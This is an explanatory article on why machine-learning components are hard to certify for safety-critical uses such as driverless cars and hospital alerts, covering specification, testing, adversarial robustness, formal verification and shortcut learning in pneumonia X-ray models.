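# Reliability of AI in life-critical uses, and why the failures of learned systems are hard to foresee

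## What reliability means when lives depend on software

In machine learning, a training procedure works out a software rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Companies and hospitals now use software built this way where a wrong output can kill. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can cause such harm. Over several decades, they have developed methods for building safety-critical systems from conventional software, with numerical targets for how rarely the systems may fail. Machine learning fits these methods badly because of what the methods require and how engineers make learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from data.

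Driverless taxis are the clearest case of lives depending on software. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, using a state regulator's data, that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. If one of these cars fails to detect a pedestrian, no driver is there to brake. In hospitals, software scans patients' records for early signs of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can kill within hours. Other programs read brain scans and alert a specialist to a likely stroke. A missed alert delays treatment that works best early. People with chest pain or suicidal thoughts also consult general-purpose chatbots, and false reassurance can keep someone who needs an ambulance at home.

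The car causes harm directly, while the alert and the chatbot cause harm when someone acts on their output. In each case, the software causes harm only through its effects on the world outside it. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so no analysis of a model alone can establish it.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system meets its requirements for a stated time under stated conditions. Take an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If its failures arrive at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that it runs for $t$ hours without one is

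$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

A pump that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ per hour, so it completes a 24-hour infusion without failing with probability $e^{-0.0024}$, or about 99.8%.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level is a judgement and varies with how the system is used. People accept more risk from an aircraft in military use than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

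Now suppose a nurse means to enter 5 millilitres an hour but enters 50. The pump delivers exactly 50 millilitres an hour all night. Every part works and the pump meets its requirement to deliver the entered rate, but the patient receives ten times the intended dose. A better motor would only make the overdose more certain. A safeguard elsewhere in the system would protect the patient, such as a stored limit for each drug above which the pump will not start.

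A system can become safer while its parts become less reliable. *Safety* gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls is safer if it has a valve that releases gas before the pressure climbs that high. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system operates as its designers intended but the situation exceeds its abilities.

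A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to an accident but doesn't always. A pump running above the safe rate is in a hazardous condition, but if the nurse notices within a minute, it will probably cause no harm. A failure mode is a distinct way the system can fail, and even a pump has several. It can run too fast, run too slowly, stop, or run correctly with a broken alarm.

Engineers also separate random failures from systematic ones. A motor bearing fails randomly. Nobody can predict when a particular one will wear out, but records from many motors give a dependable rate, and a spare motor offers protection because the two rarely wear out together. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. If a programmer confused milligrams with micrograms for one drug, every pump of that model gives the wrong dose to every patient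 on that drug, and a second copy of the program computes the same wrong dose. Software faults are always systematic because programs do not wear out. Cars that run the same driving program share its systematic failures, so a fault reaches more cars as a fleet grows. Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

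### How rarely a critical system may fail

Civil aviation has the best-known target. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition (roughly, one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard) to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. At the maximum rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have one such failure per century on average. The limit applies separately to each catastrophic condition, and an aircraft has many.

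Aviation as a whole has a very good safety record under this regime. According to an industry figure cited by the National Academies committee, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

Other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, or standards adapted from it. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 corresponds to between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$. The committee gives traffic lights at an intersection as an example of SIL 1 and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as an example of SIL 4, although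 aviation in practice has its own scheme. Higher levels involve more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation.

Targets like these suit hardware better than software. An engineer can look up how often a valve sticks and combine such rates into a figure for the whole machine. But a program with a systematic fault fails every time on the triggering input and never on any other, and nobody can test an aircraft's software for a billion hours before it carries passengers. Aviation authorities therefore approve software based on how its makers developed it. The governing document, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by the worst consequence of its failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety), and requires more work and evidence from the developer at higher levels. Meeting the Level A requirements is indirect evidence that the software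 probably has few dangerous faults, but it does not establish a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ or any other rate.

### Conventional assurance of one small function

The dose limit on the infusion pump is simple enough to follow from start to finish. The steps below condense the National Academies committee's sequence for a safety assessment. The numbers are invented for illustration.

1. The team begins with hazard analysis. Working backwards from the hazard "pump runs faster than the drug allows", engineers look for causes, such as a keying mistake, a mix-up of units, a jammed control or a corrupted table of limits. Working forwards from each part, they ask how it could fail and what would follow. They then rank what they find by likelihood and severity. An overdose of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing, so it ranks high.
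2. They write requirements. One might read: "If the pump has no stored limit for the selected drug, or if the entered rate exceeds that limit, the pump shall not start and shall sound an alarm." The sentence covers every rate that anyone could ever enter.
3. A programmer writes the code, here a single decision with two conditions, and records which requirement it implements. Reviewers check the link in both directions. A requirement without code is a gap, and code without a requirement needs an explanation or has to go.
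4. Testers derive tests from the requirement and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. With a limit of 10, they enter 9.9 and expect the pump to start, enter 10.1 and expect an alarm, then delete the limit and expect an alarm again. For the most critical aviation software, DO-178C requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and these three tests supply it. A careful tester adds 10.0 exactly, because programmers often confuse "exceeds" with "reaches".
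5. After release, nobody alters the function informally. If the manufacturer adds a drug whose doses come in micrograms, the records show which requirements, lines and tests the change touches. The team reviews those, reruns the tests and documents the result.

This work usually produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument relies on the software's rule being written down. A reviewer can read the comparison and see that it treats 10.1, 11 and 500 alike, so a handful of tests can stand for millions of possible entries. For critical code, engineers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, the statement of what it must do for every input it may receive.

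None of this protects against a wrong requirement. If a pharmacist misplaced a decimal point in the table of limits, the pump enforces the wrong limit and passes every test. Hazard analysis has a similar weakness because it depends on people thinking of the hazard, and *Safety* states plainly that no technique guarantees a complete list. Conventional software also kills people, but investigators can usually find the line or requirement that was wrong and correct it.

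### How a learned component is made

Nobody can write a rule for detecting sepsis like the dose rule. Doctors recognise sepsis from a varying combination of temperature, pulse, blood results and history, and they disagree about borderline cases. Developers therefore collect records of past patients. Each record contains an input $x_i$ (the measurements) and a label $y_i$ (whether the patient had sepsis). The developers choose a general-purpose function $f_\theta$ that turns measurements into a probability of sepsis, where $\theta$ is the function's adjustable numbers, or parameters. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters.

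At first the parameters are arbitrary and so are the outputs. Training improves them by means of a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are on the training examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\ell$ is the penalty on one of them. A common choice of penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.105 if that probability was 90%, 0.693 if it was 50%, and 4.605 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes are penalized most. The training program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter $L$, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a long list of numbers, with no line such as "if the temperature exceeds 38.5 degrees" that could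 be traced to a requirement. According to the National Academies committee, the training examples take the place of the written functional specification that an ordinary component would have.

A model can score well on its training examples by fitting their accidents, so developers keep some records out of training and test on those. If the held-out set has $m$ patients and $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's verdict on patient $j$, the test error is

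$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_j \neq y_j\big]$$

which is just the share of verdicts that were wrong. Developers can also train on growing amounts of data and plot how the accuracy improves, then use the curve to estimate how many more examples a given target would take. The committee recommends this kind of planning, and describes the choice of target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the error that remains, and the cost of dealing with that error elsewhere in the system.

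Both formulas are averages, so they can hide failures concentrated in a small group of patients. Suppose the model errs on 500 of 10,000 held-out patients, a test error of 5%, and 100 of the 10,000 are transplant recipients, whose medication can suppress the fever that usually accompanies infection. The model could be wrong about all 100 and the test error would still be 5%. Training makes such failures more likely, because improving on common cases usually lowers the average loss more than improving on rare ones. Developers can give rare or dangerous cases more weight in the loss, but they must first know which cases those are.

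A 5% error rate also differs from a 5% chance that a part breaks, because a model's errors can repeat predictably. A trained model gives the same output each time it receives the same input, unless its designers add randomness, as they do in chatbots. A model that misses a patient's sepsis at noon is likely to miss it again at one o'clock if the measurements have barely changed. Safety engineers call these systematic failures. The error rate measures how common the triggering inputs were in the test set, without identifying what triggers the failures.

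### The operational design domain

Every statement about reliability needs stated conditions. For automated systems, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather or patients the system is meant to handle. A vehicle at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation drives without human help inside its domain, for example on dry freeways in daytime, and need not work outside it. Waymo's domain included parts of 15 US cities by late October 2026, according to Hong (2026), *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

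Narrowing the domain is one of the oldest tools of safety engineering, and regulators use it too. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It was the company's second such pause of the year. The first lasted more than two months and ended in late July, according to Hubbard.

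The case also exposes a difficulty with the idea. A lawyer or a mapmaker can define "freeways", but the trouble arose where cones and temporary lanes had made the road unlike an ordinary freeway. The National Academies committee calls such settings open worlds, in which a system will meet new things even while it stays inside its domain. The committee would like each system to have a detector that recognises when it has left its domain, but notes that judging fog or rain from a camera image usually takes another learned component, which makes its own errors.

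### The gap the National Academies found

The National Academies committee concludes overall that current machine-learning components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports remarks by the committee's chair, the University of Pennsylvania engineer George Pappas, that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems call for errors of $10^{-9}$, or correct operation 99.9999999% of the time. The committee makes the same comparison using ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition on which it describes a 5% error rate as excellent, and judges the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning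 alone".

The conclusion seems right, but the arithmetic behind it is loose. The 5% is an error rate per image, while the targets in aviation and in IEC 61508 are rates of dangerous failure per hour for a whole function, so dividing one by the other does not give the size of the gap. A camera system that classified ten images a second would make 36,000 classifications an hour, and at 5% about 1,800 of them would be wrong. Most of those errors would not cause a crash, because they concern things that do not matter, last a fraction of a second, or disagree with another sensor that is right. The 5% is also not the best available figure, since elsewhere in the same work the committee puts deep learning's error on ImageNet below 3%.

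The learned component by itself is still far less reliable than a critical function requires, so the rest of the system has to make up the difference, and somebody has to show that it does. *Safety* likewise advises treating every model as an unreliable component and designing for when it is wrong. This approach can work. A system may also be acceptable without matching aviation's reliability figures if people already tolerate more risk from the activity it takes over. *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that causes far fewer accidents than human operators do, and Waymo makes a comparable argument about its cars and human drivers.

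The committee traces much of the gap to the two professions. Its first finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, which must be reconciled before the technology can deliver the promised safety. Frueh quotes Thomas Dietterich, a committee member and computer scientist at Oregon State University, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on a system's average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, above all where a person might be hit. Pappas said the two also differ in design philosophy. Safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere.

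Standards bodies have only begun to address machine learning. Many current safety standards do not consider it directly, and according to the National Academies committee, some explicitly forbid certain uses of it. The committee adds that established techniques for guarding against systematic software failures do not generally apply to machine learning, because they assume that someone built the component from a specification.

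## Why a trained model cannot be checked the way code is

Every check on the infusion pump's dose limit relied on one written sentence that covered all possible rates. The developers of a pedestrian detector have no such sentence, which affects every later check.

### Examples in place of a specification

"The component shall report a pedestrian whenever one appears in the camera image" does not define which images contain a pedestrian, although it looks like a requirement and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and a rule about those values would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and a person carrying a mattress, but exclude the life-size figure on a bus-stop poster.

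*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines this problem for the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. It discusses an earlier suggestion that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that people also need examples. If that is right, more effort would not complete the specification, and learning from examples may be the only way to build the function. Engineers can still write partial specifications, such as the paper's example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A developer could use this rule to reject some false detections, but it does not define what a pedestrian is.

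Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts the problem formally. Let $X$ be the set of inputs the model may receive and $g$ the true function, which gives the correct answer for each of them. The model $f$ is correct if

$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

For the dose limit, $g$ is the written requirement, but $g$ is usually unknown for a learned component, and developers have its value only for labelled examples.

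The labelled examples therefore serve as the specification, and the National Academies committee says this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. A colour picture of just 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so about $10^{7398}$ such pictures are possible. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but the realistic ones still vastly outnumber any collection. According to the committee, safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples gets an answer between their labels. The examples can also be wrong. If an annotator overlooks a person at the edge of a photograph, that error becomes part of the specification.

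Training a model does not check it either. As Salay and colleagues point out, training fits the model to the training set, so the model's agreement with that set is to be expected even if the set is inadequate.

### What happens to the conventional checks

The pump's reviewers traced each requirement to lines of code and back again. In a neural network, the basic unit, or neuron, computes

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + b)$$

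where the $x$ values come from the input or from earlier neurons and the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are parameters set in training. Thousands of neurons repeat this formula with different numbers. A typical weight contributes to the output for many kinds of image, so an engineer cannot point to the weights that implement "detect people in wheelchairs". Salay and colleagues add that whatever internal structure emerges is unstable. Retraining on slightly different data can rearrange it, and even the same data can produce a different network. A trace worked out with great effort for one version might not hold for the next.

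Reading the parameters does not help much more. Unlike in the dose comparison, a reviewer sees only a known formula and a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from these which images the network will get wrong. Researchers have tried since the 1990s to extract more understandable descriptions from networks. Such a description could support a safety argument, but only if it matched the network's behavior on rare inputs as well as common ones.

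Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run, fails for a different reason, which is that it is too easy to achieve. The program that evaluates a simple network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. Testing it with one photograph of an empty road runs every line. Some of the sums will be negative and others positive, so the same photograph also exercises both outcomes of the only important decision, whether to replace a result with zero. A tester could report complete coverage without ever showing the network a pedestrian. Coverage was informative for the pump because the branches in its code determined its behaviour, but a network's behaviour is determined by its weights, which coverage does not measure.

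The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 development techniques, of which 34 apply to individual software units. Salay and colleagues sorted those 34 by whether each could be used on a learned component directly, after adaptation, or not at all, and found that about 40% could not be used at all. Testing at boundary values can be used directly because it does not depend on how the component works inside. A walk-through, in which a team goes through the code together, would need adapting. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network.

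The 40% is a rough guide, because it rests on the researchers' own classification of the standard's first edition, from 2011, and counts a rule about variable names as heavily as a major test method. Salay and colleagues propose rewriting such rules in terms of their purpose, which would recover some of them. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software part requirement by requirement, adapting each one and adding new ones to fill gaps. It still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as in its infancy. The missing specification seems a much bigger loss than any single technique, since the other checks compare the component with it.

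### Coverage measures for networks

If running every line proves nothing, testers might instead ask whether they have exercised every neuron. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced this measure, neuron coverage. For a set of test inputs $T$ and a network with $N$ neurons between input and output, it is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons that exceed a threshold } t \text{ for at least one input in } T}{N}$$

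*TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that, with the threshold at zero, a test set achieves full neuron coverage if each neuron has a positive value for at least one input.

*DeepXplore* compared code coverage with neuron coverage on ten randomly chosen inputs per network and found that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thorough a test set was. However, code coverage measures so little in a neural network that it is easy to improve on. In the same work, an ordinary test set for malware detection reached 100% neuron coverage. That score means that each neuron was active at least once, but it implies very little about the combinations of active neurons, which determine the output.

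Most of the evidence on neuron coverage, the original measure, suggests that higher coverage does not reliably find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron coverage and several refinements of it with the faults exposed by many subsets of test inputs, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, replicated an earlier comparison of two ways to generate tests. Searching for inputs that raise coverage exposed fewer defects and did less to make the networks robust than searching with gradients, which indicate how to change an input to mislead the network. But retraining with the gradient-based method did not repair the defects that the coverage search had found, so the coverage search may find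 failures that the gradient search misses.

A prominent opposing claim comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which proposed a criterion based on how the outputs of a whole layer of neurons are distributed. It reported a strong positive correlation between this criterion and a test set's power to reveal faults. It also argued that some older measures rise in response to artificial disturbances in the input, whether or not these expose a fault. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) has since reviewed the new criterion critically, with experiments of its own. Even if some coverage measure turns out to track faults well, it would only help testers choose inputs, and a person would still have to supply the right answer for each new input.

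### Adversarial examples

Because the pump's rule is visible, a tester can extend a few results to every other rate. For a network, the tester has to rely on the smoothness assumption, which can fail even between nearly identical inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change the model's output. The usual method uses the same kind of calculation as training, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed, works out how a small change in each pixel would raise the loss, and changes the pixels accordingly.

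Tiny changes to an image can be enough to make a system fail because their effects can add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each pixel by 0.03 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.03 where the weight is negative. Each change raises the score by only 0.0003, but together they raise it by about 0.92. If the changes were the same size but in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.017. Real networks are not simple sums, but the example shows how a system can withstand thousands of random disturbances and still fail under a deliberately chosen one of the same size.

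Researchers define robustness by means of a radius. A classifier $f$ is robust at the input $x$ within radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ such that } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the same label to every image in the neighbourhood, meaning every image whose values all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original's. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier labels the whole neighbourhood correctly. A common choice of $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 256-level brightness scale, a change that a person would barely notice. For a 32-by-32 colour picture, the neighbourhood can contain around $10^{3780}$ images, so nobody can test them all.

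RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers at this radius on a standard set of such pictures with ten classes. An ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of the clean images correctly and 0.0% under attack. In the April 2026 version of the list, the best defended network, which was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. An influential 2018 defence scores 44.04% under attack, so defences have improved, but the leading entry dates from 2024. With 100 classes, the best accuracy under attack is 42.66%.

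Even these figures are upper limits, because an attack that hasn't been tried yet could lower them. One network on the ten-class list scored 75.28% against the standard set of attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack designed for it lowered its score to 73.10%. Several older defences score below 2%.

Flickering light will not necessarily make a car's camera fail, because natural changes to an image are not chosen to cause errors. Deliberate attacks are partly a security problem, although the National Academies committee notes that researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. In testing, a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on another that looks identical to a person. Robustness at 8/255 also does not cover the changes that occur on a road. For example, shifting a pedestrian sideways by one pixel can change the values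 along the person's outline by far more than 8 steps.

### Proofs about networks

A mathematical proof can cover a whole neighbourhood at once. Consider a toy network with two inputs $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A verification program first works out the range of each neuron. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows both neurons to be large at once, which can't happen. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $a \ge b$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = h_1 \le 1$. If $a < b$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = h_2 \le 1$. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If it had been false, the program could have returned a counterexample,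 an input for which $y$ exceeds 1.5.

Splitting is also why the method takes so much computation. Each neuron is either at zero or above it, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle require $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Practical verifiers search for bounds tight enough to rule out most cases without examining them.

The standard historical example is a family of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for networks made of the neurons described above, and applied it to these networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that researchers still use as a benchmark. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs score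 the possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The benchmark has ten properties, each of which limits what a network may output anywhere within a given range of aircraft states. The first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each.

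ACAS Xu suits this treatment because its five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can use them directly to write a condition such as "if the other aircraft is this far away and this fast". Nobody can write "if there is a pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so the property in most image benchmarks is instead that the label stays the same for images close to one that somebody has already labelled.

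Kaulen and colleagues list 25 benchmarks for 2025. The selection below shows the range that researchers entered, but the tools did not necessarily solve every case.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Two safety conditions hold for every state within set bounds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Limits on the advisories for given ranges of aircraft states |
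| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives changes of 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The label survives tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The networks have grown enormously since 2017, but the properties checked for images remain narrow. A guarantee that covers a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre is little use on a road. The transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of clean images correctly. One object-detection benchmark used a much smaller network in place of the main part of a well-known detector, to make verification simpler. The National Academies committee judged that these methods handle only highly restrictive classes of change and do not scale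 to large, deep networks. The committee's first point still seems right, but the 2025 entries qualify the second somewhat, since people now at least attempt networks with over a hundred million parameters.

The best tool in the main part of the VNN-COMP contest settled 2,575 cases, proving the required property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. These totals do not show how often networks in use are safe, because the proposers chose cases to challenge the tools. Some proposers removed every case that a simple method could prove, and one benchmark consists entirely of cases with hidden counterexamples. Some counterexamples broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof about a network's mathematical formula may therefore not hold exactly for the network running on a car's chip.

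Making a network easy to verify can greatly reduce its accuracy. One 2020 entry on RobustBench is proven to label 32.24% of the test images correctly under any perturbation within radius 8/255, but it labels only 44.73% of the unperturbed images correctly. Such a proof also depends on the labelled examples, just as a test does. It shows that the answer stays the same under small changes to a particular photograph, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian unlike any in the collection.

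### Whether conventional software is any different

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject much of this contrast in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's performance). They argue that surprising behaviour is nothing new in complex hardware and software, and that believing machine learning to be an entirely new kind of engineering has led developers to abandon requirements engineering, the work of establishing and recording what a system must do. Their examples include two famous bugs in Intel processors, one of which made the chip get certain divisions wrong, and they hold that complete testing would have revealed both. They also point out that developers carefully trace requirements to the implementation only where regulation is heavy, as in medical devices and flight control. The infusion pump therefore makes conventional software look much better documented than most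 of it is.

Much of this is correct. A company that uses neural networks can still state where its system may operate, what harm it must avoid, which kinds of people and weather the data must include, and who decided each of these things. The National Academies committee asks for such specifications, including how much training data is needed and how it must vary. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, attributes some of the hazards of AI systems to a lack of clear requirements. As an example of a requirement that engineers can write, Khlaaf says that an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

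That example also shows the objection's limits. Engineers can check the rule about lane boundaries precisely if they know where the other road users are. In the car, that information comes from the learned detector, and no requirement defines which images contain a road user. Careful requirements work is well worth doing because it reduces the part that nobody can specify, but it does not eliminate that part.

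Arithmetic fixes the right answer to every division, so any second calculator can expose a wrong one, and engineers can prove a circuit correct against the rules of arithmetic. The division bug was hard to catch because testers had to find the inputs that triggered it. To catch a detector missing a pedestrian, testers have to find the inputs and also need a person to judge each answer. An engineer can correct a faulty circuit or line of code and show what the correction affects, but retraining a network to fix one fault may change its behaviour on unrelated inputs.

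Kroll and colleagues' broader claim that safe components do not guarantee a safe system is better supported. The pump that delivered an overdose, for example, was working perfectly. This is a reason to do more than check components, but it doesn't make learned components any easier to check.

Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard could require conventional programming wherever engineers can fully specify a function, and relax the demand for a complete specification only for functions such as perception. They also advise against encouraging the use of a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it has no separate parts to assess. Under their scheme, a car's functions that are as easy to specify as a dose limit would stay in ordinary code, and its pedestrian detector would be a learned component. The National Academies committee concludes that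 verifying such a detector has to rely on testing.

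## Models that pass the same tests but have learned different rules

Verifying a learned component has to rely on testing, and a good test score shows that the model's rule gives the right answers on examples like those in the training data. Many different rules can give those answers, including some that have little to do with the task.

### How a test can reward the wrong rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position. Position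 was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

The training had worked as designed, because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, and position predicted it perfectly. Developers usually pick the held-out examples at random from the same collection, so position predicts the label there too, and a network that relies on it passes the test. A rule based on shape would also have passed, and so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

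The same thing happens with photographs. The National Academies committee mentions a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs and took snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner, which leaves a mark on the image. A model using Rule A reports pneumonia if the lungs show a cloudy patch, and a model using Rule B reports it if the image has the mark. In the hospital's test set, the patch and the mark always occur together, so both models give the same results. In use, some patients with pneumonia walk to the ordinary scanner, and the model using Rule B would miss their pneumonia.

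| Group | Cloudy patch | Portable mark | Patients in the test | Patients in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, X-rayed in bed | Yes | Yes | 300 | 270 |
| No pneumonia | No | No | 700 | 670 |
| Pneumonia, walked to the scanner | Yes | No | 0 | 60 |

Both rules get all 1,000 test patients right. In use, Rule A is still right every time, but Rule B misses all 60 patients who walked, which is 18% of the pneumonia cases. Its overall accuracy is still 94%, which might not alarm anyone. A test on 100,000 patients from the original source would not have shown a difference between the rules either, because it would have included nobody from the third group.

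### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and asthma

The best-known medical evidence comes from research models built between the 1990s and 2020. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

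The researchers trained a network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together and scored it by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A model could get most of the way to an AUC of 0.931 just by recognising the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH, which happens in about 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73 of pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both images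 come from the same place and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on the test set and measured 0.861.

A network trained to recognise the hospital identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source.

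To test whether pneumonia models exploited this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sources had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the unequal rates created the shortcut, because the researchers had changed little else. The Indiana figures are imprecise, however, because only 39 of the images there were labelled as pneumonia.

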